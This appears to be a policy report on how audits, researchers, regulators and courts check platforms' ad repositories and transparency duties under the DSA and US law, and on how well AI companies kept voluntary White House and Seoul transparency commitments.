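Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with the law, including the rules on ad repositories and transparency reports. The auditing firm can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired a smaller specialist,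 Holistic AI.

The auditor grades the platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, and can decline to give an opinion if it has too little evidence. A single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. In 2024 every service except Wikipedia got a negative overall opinion, according to Tech Policy Press. In 2025, 19 of the 21 services that had published their audits got a negative overall opinion, according to the magazine Compact.

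An auditor's overall opinion gives little information about how far a service complied. X and Booking.com both got negative opinions, but by Zornetta's count, FTI found that X complied with 72 of 83 duties, while Deloitte found that Booking.com complied with 33 of 80.

The auditors found 12 of the 19 services fully compliant with the basic duty to publish a transparency report. EY judged Facebook and Instagram partly compliant. Deloitte judged Booking.com non-compliant and could not reach a conclusion on LinkedIn. In X's *Independent Audit* (2024), FTI reported that X had published its first transparency report late, had initially left out five months of user numbers because of a technical problem, and had given no accuracy figures by language for its moderation.

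A careful reader could have found most of those faults without inside access. Auditors could have added more by explaining why transparency reports disagreed with the EU's database, but Zornetta found that few systematically compared the two. FTI correctly noted that X had a process for sending statements of reasons to the database. Trujillo and colleagues later found from the public data that X never sent one for a post it had removed solely for breaking its own rules.

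### An ad repository that passed its audit

FTI's overall opinion of X was negative, but it judged that X's ad repository complied with the law and contained everything required, including the content of each ad. X cited that judgement in its defence when the European Commission investigated the repository. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) still found X in breach and said the Commission did not have to accept an audit "at face-value".

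FTI had noticed serious problems with the repository. Its staff couldn't get the API to work, although Article 39 requires one, and they described the search results as "overly challenging for the average user". FTI seems to have graded the repository mainly on whether it existed and had the right fields, and to have addressed usability through recommendations instead.

The Commission found in its own tests that X's tool made users wait 200 seconds for a report. When Commission staff bypassed this delay, they got reports in 15 seconds without errors. The repository gave only links to the ads, as Mozilla had found, and did not keep the information for the required year.

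The Commission also relied on an outside researcher, Paul Bouchaud of the French institute ISC-PIF, who had records of 31,362 ads that X had shown to 151 users in France. Bouchaud searched for a random sample of 250 of these ads and found 58%. In a separate sample of 11,045 ads from large advertisers, Bouchaud found 52%. That sample left out one advertiser whose ads were all missing, and including it lowers the share to 47%.

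Mozilla, by contrast, had found all 100 of the X ads it looked for. The European Commission attributed the difference to Bouchaud's method and larger sample. Timing probably mattered too, since Mozilla had searched after only a day, while some of Bouchaud's ads were months old.

### Duties that auditors skipped

When the Commission is investigating whether a platform has met a particular duty, most audit firms give no opinion on that duty. KPMG skipped TikTok's ad repository for this reason in 2024. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the next audit of X, skipped ten provisions, including those on the ad repository and researchers' access to data. BDO wrote that its overall opinion had to be negative because it could not test those ten provisions, and that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". X had also received a negative opinion the year before, but for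 quite different reasons.

The firms argue that they can't be confident in their conclusions because the Commission may have evidence against the platform that they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that the law contains no such exception, and that an audit is especially useful where a regulator already suspects a problem. FTI had criticised X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating them, which showed that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation.

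X then replaced FTI with BDO, while the other platforms kept their auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Other audit firms could easily suspect that X dropped FTI for being critical, and might be more cautious as a result, although the switch doesn't prove that this was the reason.

### Checking documents and checking behaviour

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok checked compliance with duties that depend on software. It argues that the auditors mostly confirmed that a control existed when they looked. This works well for accounting systems, which change slowly, but less well for recommendation software, which changes constantly.

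One of these duties is the ban on using profiling to show ads to minors, which applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. EY accepted Meta's definition, which relies on the age the user states, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how the company distinguishes minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure.

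When auditing a different duty, KPMG admitted that it couldn't tell whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok got negative grades where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube got positive grades for claims without supporting statistics. This gives auditors who want to please a client a reason to disclose less about the limits of their tests.

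Holznagel found little sign of extensive testing. To test one duty in the Facebook audit, EY describes inspecting a single user's notice to see whether Facebook had sent a confirmation. EY had also agreed with Meta not to give legal interpretations, so it used Meta's own definitions where the law was vague. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, which Meta took to mean at least seven times in a year. EY could check that Meta applied this threshold, but not whether it was a reasonable reading of the law. Still, the public learned of the threshold only through the published audit.

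The auditors have a reasonable case for concentrating on controls. Facebook alone makes well over 100 million moderation decisions in six months, and a firm can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Establishing that the procedure behind them works tells the firm something about them all. Bank auditors similarly examine how a bank monitors suspicious transactions instead of reviewing every transaction. The EU's rules also require reasonable assurance but set no benchmarks, and a firm that invented its own could fail a platform that a court would later clear. EY adds that algorithms may not work consistently as intended, so it gives no opinion on their design or operation.

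This case is strongest for counts, where a sound procedure should produce a correct total. It is weaker for software that estimates ages or selects videos, because a company can follow its documented procedure exactly and still get bad results. EY's point about inconsistent algorithms is a reason to test them more.

Zornetta found that most of the auditors relied more on checking samples and individual cases than on evaluating controls, which complicates the criticism a little. But they took most of their evidence from the platforms and rarely produced their own. They could have produced more with fairly little effort, since Solarova and colleagues used test accounts on TikTok to collect 7,095 videos in ten days.

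### Facebook shuts out the Ad Observatory

Platforms can stop independent researchers from producing this kind of evidence. Edelson and McCoy, who had worked on both audits of Facebook's Ad Library, also ran the NYU Ad Observatory. Its volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the ads Facebook and YouTube showed them.

On 3 August 2021 Facebook announced that it had disabled the researchers' personal accounts. It also closed the account of a lead engineer on the project, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented Edelson and McCoy. Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook also cut off the team's access to its political ad archive, although the extension continued to send data. The team had finished collecting data for its second audit that February.

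Facebook said it was stopping unauthorised scraping, the automated copying of data from its site, to protect other users' privacy. It had reason to worry about outsiders collecting data, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users without their informed consent. But Ad Observer looked only at the contents of the ad frame and did not collect comments or other user details, according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*.

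Facebook also said it had acted in line with a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Two days later, Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), Levine called the suggestion that the order required Facebook's actions "inaccurate" and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged this. Levine wrote that the order did not prevent Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest" (quoted in The Hill's *FTC hits Facebook over ‘inaccurate’ explanation for banning researchers*). Levine added that Facebook had broken a commitment to contact the FTC in advance.

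The letter refuted Facebook's legal excuse but not its whole privacy argument, because the FTC said only that Facebook could make an exception. Facebook could still decide which research was too risky for its users' privacy, even when the research was about Facebook.

### A dataset that left out half the users

Researchers who get data from the company they are studying avoid disputes about scraping, but they have to trust the company to supply the right data. Social Science One, an academic group that began working with Facebook in 2018, arranged for researchers to study how people viewed and shared web links on the site.

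In September 2021 The New York Times reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had told researchers that the data covered everyone, but it had included only users who engaged with political pages enough for it to infer their leanings. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy discovered the problem when he found that the dataset didn't match a report on widely viewed content that Facebook had published that August. Facebook apologised to the researchers and blamed a technical error.

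The missing half were people with no clear political leaning, who probably share fewer political links, so a study based on the dataset could have made Facebook's users look more partisan than they were. Giglietto needed a second source to notice the error, because a table of totals doesn't show that half the people are missing. An auditor who traced the totals back to Facebook's internal logs might have found it without a second source.

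### The closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle was a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought it in 2016, and many journalists and researchers came to rely on it. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, although Mozilla and many other organisations had asked the company to keep it running until January 2025.

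Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which it said gave a more complete picture. The new tool includes data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as the number of views on each post. But Meta opened it only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, so most news organisations lost access. A reporter who wants to know what is spreading the week before an election usually can't wait for an academic partner to apply.

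### What the DSA's Article 40 gives researchers

Article 40 gives researchers in the EU a legal claim to data, so that they no longer depend entirely on a platform's goodwill. It has two main routes:

- For public data, such as posts anyone can see, eligible researchers apply to the platform, which must give them access without undue delay.
- For data that only the platform holds, researchers apply to a national regulator. If the regulator approves them, it orders the platform to provide what they need to study the risks the law covers. The platform can ask for changes within 15 days, for instance to protect trade secrets.

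In its December 2025 decision, the Commission found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. For the first few months, X had no defined process for applications and charged researchers for API access. It then interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, set data limits too low, and prohibited researchers from scraping public posts themselves. X replied that it had legitimate reasons to restrict indiscriminate scraping and had struck a reasonable balance in the absence of guidance. According to Zornetta, FTI had judged X compliant on researcher access too.

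The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for correcting this. That put the deadline in spring 2026, more than two and a half years after the duty began to apply. In October 2025 the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to request public data.

The route to internal data opened even later, because the detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025. BDO recorded no requests to X for internal data up to the end of June that year. The first full year in which researchers could use the route was 2026, and much of that year's research on ads and moderation still relied on test accounts, volunteers' browsers and the public Transparency Database. Studies based on internal data may take longer, since researchers need a regulator's approval before they can begin.

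### What each kind of checker can find

The two kinds of checker are good at answering different questions.

| Question | Hired auditor | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company add up its figures correctly? | Can recalculate them from internal records | Can usually find an error only if another source contradicts the figures |
| Did it label posts correctly? | Could relabel a sample, but EY's assessment of Meta did not cover this | Usually can't see the posts a platform has removed |
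| Does the repository contain the ads users saw? | Could compare it with the platform's delivery records | Can look up ads from volunteers' feeds, but only a small sample |
| Does the software treat users as the law requires? | Could combine test accounts with internal data | Can use test accounts, but can't see why the software made a choice |

Hired audit firms could do many things that they mostly haven't done. Better access would change little, because the law already entitles them to the data. They have more reason to worry about losing a client than about missing a fault, and they can meet the profession's standards without running the most revealing tests.

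Published independent research may overstate how often platforms fail, because a study that finds a platform at fault is easier to publish and attracts more attention than one that finds nothing wrong. But other people can often check a researcher's method and repeat the test, while much of an auditor's evidence stays confidential.

Outside researchers also struggle to find information that a company has never released. If an AI developer ran ten safety tests and published only the eight with reassuring results, a researcher with access only to the released model might never learn of the other two. A hired auditor could find them in the developer's internal records if its contract required it to look.

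## Fines, binding commitments and companies that stopped selling political ads

By early 2024 researchers had shown that several ad repositories were incomplete or hard to search, but they had no power to make the companies fix them. In the EU, the European Commission has that power. On the same day in December 2025, it resolved its cases over the repositories of X and TikTok, fining X and accepting binding commitments from TikTok. In the United States, disclosure laws also have to survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Washington State has won a $35 million judgment against Meta but still hasn't obtained full compliance. Meta and Google have avoided some disclosure laws by no longer selling political ads where those laws apply.

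### The fine on X

The Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, about four months after the repository duty took effect. It gave its preliminary view in July 2024 and fined X €120 million 17 months later, on 5 December 2025. This was the first fine under the DSA.

Only part of the fine was for the repository. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists two other breaches. X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, and it had misled users with its blue checkmark. The mark once meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind an account, but X let anyone buy it.

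Users of X's ad repository had to name an advertiser and a single country before they could search. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that this prevented anyone from discovering a campaign they didn't already know about. According to the EU's decision, each report took 200 seconds because X's tool released it, even if it was empty, only after the user's browser had checked for it 100 times, once every two seconds. Looking up one advertiser in all 27 member states would have taken 27 searches and, if run one after another, an hour and a half of waiting.

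The files were hard to use once they arrived. *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision* (Jackson and Szóka, 2026) reports that a single entry could appear as many as 57 times, which made some files several gigabytes in size and too large for other companies' software to open. The API returned an error even to users who paid $100 for access.

An advertiser could erase evidence by deleting a post, which permanently removed its content from the repository. The law requires platforms to keep that content for a year. Fabbri reports that deleted and suspended accounts probably explain why Bouchaud found only 58% of the ads in the French sample.

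Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the decision a pretext for censorship and described its complaints about the repository, such as X's use of a spreadsheet, as technicalities. Some of the faults sound minor on their own, but Jackson and Szóka argue that together the faults made the repository essentially useless. They also note that none of the three breaches depended on what X allowed people to say.

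The committee obtained the decision by subpoena and released it in late January 2026 (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*). The Commission published it months later (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*). Until then, other platforms had no official text showing what the Commission expected of a search tool. Fabbri argues that confidentiality doesn't justify such secrecy, because outsiders could have repeated most of the tests behind the decision.

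X had 60 working days to explain how it would stop misleading users with the checkmark, and 90 to submit a plan for the repository and researcher access. It could face periodic penalties if it failed to comply. The Commission also addressed the decision to X's parent companies and to Elon Musk personally, so X couldn't avoid the fine by leaving a subsidiary to pay it.

X challenged the decision in court on 16 February 2026, according to *X fined €120M in the first Digital Services Act penalty*. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that the Commission approved X's action plan on 15 July. By then the repository duty had been in force for almost three years. Approval means that the Commission found the plan adequate, but finding out whether the repository works would require a new check against users' feeds.

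### TikTok's binding commitments

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued a preliminary finding on 15 May 2025. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission preliminarily findings* says the Commission analysed internal company documents, tested TikTok's tools and interviewed experts. The Commission concluded that TikTok's ad repository gave too little information about the content of ads, the people they targeted and who had paid for them, and that the public couldn't search it properly.

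TikTok offered to fix these faults, and the Commission accepted its commitments on the day it fined X. A senior EU official told Agence Europe that the aim was "not to impose fines at all costs but to see platforms comply" (*European Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on transparency of its advertising repository*).

According to ÖIAT, TikTok promised to:

- show the full content of each ad, including the web address it links to;
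- add new information within 24 hours;
- disclose the targeting criteria and the make-up of the audience reached;
- provide more ways to search and filter.

The commitments bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026), and the Commission can fine the company for breaking them. They are also easier to check than the law itself. Article 39's "reasonable efforts" requirement is open to dispute, but anyone who sees an ad on TikTok can look for it in the ad archive 24 hours later.

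| | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Proceedings opened | 18 December 2023 | 19 February 2024 |
| Preliminary finding | July 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
| Outcome on 5 December 2025 | €120 million fine | Binding commitments, no fine |
| Next step | Action plan approved on 15 July 2026 | Commitments due in stages over 2 to 12 months |

When ÖIAT checked in April 2026, TikTok hadn't carried out any of these promises. The earliest deadline should have passed in February, so TikTok was apparently late with at least one. But ÖIAT doesn't say which were already due, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports deadlines of up to twelve months. The last one falls in early December 2026, so outsiders haven't had time to test the result.

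Both routes were slow. TikTok's commitments came 22 months after proceedings began, and the fine on X came after nearly 24. An agreement may still produce a working repository sooner than a fine, because the company has less reason to fight it in court. But a company could offer commitments mainly to avoid a fine and then delay carrying them out, so the Commission needs to check that each one has been met when it falls due.

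On 4 November 2026, the Commission began collecting evidence for guidelines on ad repositories, in a consultation that ran until 2 December. The duty to keep these repositories had taken effect more than three years earlier. Guidelines could settle questions that each company has so far decided for itself, such as whether users must be able to search the text of ads. ÖIAT wants text search to be a minimum requirement, which Google's and Snapchat's repositories would not currently meet.

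Better repositories would still leave out much of what a regulator needs to know. Even one that contained every scam ad a platform ran might not show how many the platform stopped. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the DSA has so far not made it clearer how well large platforms prevent harm from their advertising systems.

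### Washington State's judgment against Meta

Washington State has required disclosure of campaign spending since 1972, and in 2018 it extended its rules for companies that sell political ads to cover online platforms. Anyone may ask a platform for its records on a political ad, and the platform must provide them within two business days or publish them online. The records include the payer's name and address, the exact cost, how the buyer paid, the number of views, and the audience the ad targeted and reached.

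In December 2018 Facebook received a $200,000 penalty for failing to answer two requests fully. It soon announced it would stop accepting ads about candidates, elections or ballot initiatives in the state. But such ads kept appearing and people kept asking about them, and the state sued in April 2020.

Meta doesn't dispute that its answers broke the law. Its Ad Library contained much of the required information, but according to the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), it lacked the payer's street address, the exact cost and payment details, the audience targeted and the number of views.

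In 2022 a trial judge found 822 violations, imposed the maximum penalty of $10,000 for each and tripled the total to $24.66 million because Meta had broken the law intentionally. The judge also tripled the state's legal costs, which brought the judgment to $35.18 million. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026) says the penalty is believed to be the largest for a campaign finance violation in US history.

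The size of the penalty depended heavily on what the court counted as one violation. The case concerned 12 requests from three people, covering 411 ads. The judge counted each ad twice because more than one person had asked about it.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Each request not fully answered (Meta's reading) | At most 12 | $360,000 |
| Each ad, however many people ask about it | 411 | $12.33 million |
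| Each ad, every time someone asks about it | 822 | $24.66 million |

Under Meta's reading, a company could withhold the records of one ad or 10,000 for the same fine, so hiding a large campaign would cost less than hiding several small ones. Under the judge's reading, the penalty grows whenever another person asks for the same records, even if the public learns nothing more from the answer. Counting each ad once, however many people ask about it, avoids both problems.

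On 18 June 2026 the nine justices of the state's Supreme Court split into three groups of three. Six agreed that Meta was liable. The other three wanted a trial on how much the law burdened Meta. Six justices accepted the count of 822, but three of them thought the penalty unconstitutionally excessive. The penalty stood by default because there was no majority to uphold or overturn it.

Much of the dispute was about what compliance would cost. The state's expert estimated that adding a Washington section to the Ad Library would cost about $200,000, as much as Facebook's penalty in 2018. Meta's expert replied that the company would have trouble identifying every political ad and would need people to review ads continually. But Meta never estimated the cost in more than two years of exchanging evidence, and it conceded in court that it could comply. The lead opinion counted the lack of an estimate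 against Meta, since only the company could have supplied one.

Meta's point about identifying political ads is still serious, since even the researchers who audited the Ad Library sometimes disagreed about which ads were political. Washington's law mainly concerns candidates and ballot measures, which are easier to recognise than social issues, but Meta would need to find ads that no buyer had declared as political. One request covered every political ad shown in the state since 2016, according to Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026). Two business days is very little time to answer such a request unless the records are already in order.

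Meta proposed a narrower law covering only ads that the buyer declares political. The second audit of the Ad Library suggests such a law would work well for ordinary campaigns, since openly political pages in the United States declared almost all their ads. It would fail for buyers who pose as someone else, as the Russian buyers did in 2016. The lead opinion rejected the proposal because mislabelled ads would go unreported.

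Meta also argued that campaigns already report much of this information. The lead opinion answered that the platform has audience data that campaigns lack, and that two overlapping reports let the public check one against the other. German regulators had used the same method when they compared Facebook's two reports on removed posts.

Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed on 13 November, asks the US Supreme Court to take the case. A state judge has paused an order requiring "full compliance" with the law, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*. Interest on the penalty has been accumulating at 12% a year, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, so delay costs Meta money. But the state has been seeking these records since 2020, and voters have gone without them in several elections.

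### The limits on compelled disclosure in the United States

US courts treat legally required disclosure as compelled speech, and whether they uphold a disclosure law often depends on how strictly they review it. Under "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive, the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. "Exacting scrutiny", which courts usually apply to campaign disclosure, requires a law to have a substantial connection to an important interest and be narrowly tailored to it, but not to be the least restrictive option. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells.

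In 2018, Maryland passed a law similar to Washington's. It required online platforms, including newspapers' websites, to publish who bought each political ad and how much they paid. The Washington Post and other newspapers sued, and in December 2019 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Maryland from enforcing the law against them (*Washington Post v. McManus*).

The court's main argument was that a disclosure duty on platforms can reduce political speech in a way that a duty on candidates does not. A candidate wants to win and will probably keep advertising even if the law requires disclosure. A platform carries the ads only to make money, so it may drop them once the burden of disclosure outweighs the revenue. Google had already stopped taking political ads in Maryland. The court also doubted that the law would do much against foreign interference, since the Russian operation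 had relied largely on unpaid posts. It concluded that the law "burdens too much and furthers too little", a phrase Meta now quotes.

Meta says this ruling conflicts with the one in Washington. The two do conflict, but more narrowly than Meta suggests, because the court in *McManus* limited its ruling to news outlets and declined to decide how the law would apply to social media. Forcing a newspaper to publish something is especially sensitive in US law. Still, the argument about incentives applies to any business that sells ads, and three of Washington's nine justices found it persuasive.

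A 2022 California law on transparency reports required large social media companies to tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how often they acted against each. X sued the state's attorney general, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that a company would have to express a view on controversial subjects, because people disagree about what counts as hate speech or disinformation. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those requirements, but companies still had to publish their terms of service.

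The EU's common template for transparency reports sorts moderation decisions into similar categories. Researchers needed those categories to compare eight platforms with the EU's database, but an American state that copied the template would risk losing in court. The state would probably be safer asking for totals of removed posts and successful appeals, sorted by each company's own rules. Readers could then check one company over time, though comparing companies would be difficult.

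Courts usually let governments demand plain facts. For an AI developer, a model's score on a specified test would be much closer to such a fact than an explanation of what the developer considers disinformation. A requirement to describe how serious a risk is would fall somewhere between the two, since experts disagree about AI risks as well.

### Why Google and Meta left political advertising in the EU

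In 2024 the EU adopted a separate law on political ads, the regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising. Most of it took effect on 10 October 2025. Every political ad must carry a label and a notice stating who paid, how much, which election or law the ad concerns and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Platforms may use personal data to target political ads only if the user has explicitly consented. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's annual turnover.

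Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the law took effect. Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025, which also covered ads on social issues. Both complained of legal uncertainty, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The law covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws, so it could apply to a charity's ad about a climate bill.

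These exits could be evidence that the duties were unworkable. Meta, Google and Yahoo had all stopped selling political ads in Washington State, even though their systems differed. Facebook's record of misjudging undeclared ads also gave Meta good reason to fear a law that penalises each mistake. MediaPost's *Tech Industry Backs Meta In Battle Over Political Ads* quotes industry groups as saying that Washington's law "promotes only silence".

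Others think the companies left to avoid scrutiny. The trial judge in Washington concluded that Meta didn't want to "let the public see how the sausage is made", and the Valley Record's *Pity poor Meta, suffering so in WA* makes a similar argument. There is some support for this view, since Facebook declined to publish advertisers' targeting choices when it opened its archive in 2018 and later withheld them, along with other records, in Washington.

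But Meta now publishes targeting criteria for all ads in the EU, as Article 39 requires, so it can supply at least that part of what Washington requires. It hasn't left the EU to avoid Article 39, which would mean giving up all its advertising there. Political ads are a small part of its business, and it can stop selling them and still sell other ads.

This difference in what a company stands to lose explains the exits better than either motive alone. Meta said Washington's law makes political ads "financially irrational", which is a claim about profit more than about whether compliance is possible. Even a company with nothing to hide might drop a product that earned little and carried a risk of large fines. Higher penalties wouldn't necessarily help, since they would also make leaving more attractive. Meta verified its advertisers in Taiwan, where leaving would have meant giving up all its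 advertising.

When a company stops selling political ads, other people bear most of the harm. The Washington Supreme Court acknowledged that Meta's ban may hurt candidates with little money, who rely on cheap targeted ads. Well-funded campaigns can buy television time instead. According to the lead opinion, Meta chose the ban, and the law's purpose was transparency, whatever the number of ads. That may settle the legal question, but a legislature that wants voters to be informed should still count the lost ads as a harm.

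An exit also does not remove every political ad. Political ads continued to run in Washington after Meta's ban, and on Facebook during its pause after the 2020 US election. A ban stops the advertisers who would have labelled their ads honestly. Those who ignore it have to present their ads as non-political, so the platform must identify them without a label from the advertiser.

In the EU, Article 39 provides a partial safeguard because a political ad that gets past Meta's ban should still appear in the company's general repository, though without a political label or the amount spent. In October 2026, a year after Meta stopped selling political ads, the EU began a pilot of a public repository for online political ads. That repository can collect the ads that other companies still sell and label, but anyone looking for undeclared political ads on Google or Meta will have to search those companies'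 general repositories.

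## How well AI companies have kept their voluntary transparency commitments

An AI company faced no fine for breaking a promise it made at the White House in 2023 or in Seoul in 2024. The White House also set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises. Outside researchers have done most of the checking, mainly by reading what the companies publish about themselves.

### Scoring the White House pledges

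*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Most of the eight pledges were too loosely worded to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 short excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question. For example, the pledge on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, became three questions: whether the company stored the weights securely, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

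A company got a point only if it had published evidence itself by 31 December 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers independently answered all 480 questions (30 for each of 16 companies) and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the pledges' ambiguous wording, such as a commitment to "protecting children" that doesn't say how.

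The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied even more between pledges than between companies.

| Pledge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
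| Adversarial testing | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The highest score partly reflects a rule that automatically gave companies full marks for the pledge on audio and images if they made neither. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make such content averaged 84%.

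The study's abstract puts the lowest score, for protecting model weights, at 17%, apparently because it counts Palantir as scoring zero, while the detailed table gives Palantir full marks. The score is low either way, but the companies promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they do it, and a detailed description could help a thief. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company's security may still be good. Companies have less reason to keep quiet about rewards for reporting flaws, since people can't respond to a reward they don't know about. Half the companies scored zero on that pledge.

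Only the public reporting pledge itself required companies to publish anything. Only five of the 16 companies reported safety evaluations. All 16 described what their models could do, but they hardly needed a pledge to do that, because it also advertises the models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), all scored at least 66% and averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and none scored above 53%. The study accepted membership as evidence of information sharing, which could earn a company two of the 30 points, but that accounts for only about seven percentage points of the gap. A likelier reason is that the White House wrote the pledges with the leading model developers in mind and then asked companies with quite different businesses to sign nearly the same text. The gap doesn't show that joining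 the Forum makes a company keep its promises.

### How Amazon scored six out of seven

To score Amazon on public reporting, for example, the researchers divided the pledge into seven questions and looked for answers in Amazon's documents about Nova, its main family of models.

| What the pledge asks a company to report | What Amazon had published | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark results | 1 |
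| Limitations | A description of Nova's limitations | 1 |
| Appropriate uses | Intended uses | 1 |
| Inappropriate uses | A statement that Nova isn't designed to give legal, medical or financial advice, among other things | 1 |
| Safety evaluations | A statement that it had tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 1 |
| Risks to society | An account of its tests for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism | 1 |
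| Results of adversarial testing | The methods, but not the results | 0 |

Six points out of seven is 86%. Deducting the missing point is sensible, because a reader who knows only that testers attacked a model can't tell whether they succeeded. But every point has the same weight, so a company earns the same credit for listing inappropriate uses as for reporting on weapons tests. The point for safety evaluations also doesn't depend on whether the tests were hard enough to find a dangerous ability.

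The study was also generous in giving companies credit for a constructive step even if they did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than safety. Its 100 questions are about how a company built its main model, how the model behaves and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, reports an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

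| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 |

The method changed each time, so these averages are a poor measure of how much companies' behaviour changed. The 2024 edition kept the first edition's questions but let companies publish new information in their reports, which they did for about 17 of the 100 questions on average. The 2025 edition rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

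Six companies that were in both of the last two editions also scored lower, so new entrants can't explain the whole decline. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. The new questions may explain some of these drops. For Anthropic and Mistral, the change from company reports to the researchers' own searches may also have contributed.

AI21 Labs is a clearer case of a company becoming less open. It disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025. It still had one of the highest scores in 2025, at 66, so a company can score well overall even after it stops disclosing some information.

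IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but only 53% on the White House pledges. The Frontier Model Forum's members, which led on those pledges, all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but have little to gain from a very good one. The results also differ because the two studies measured different things. IBM could earn points in the index for explaining where its data came from, which the White House pledges didn't mention.

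No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has already seen the questions can do well from memory, so readers can't be sure what the test scores in safety reports measure.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Nine days later the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

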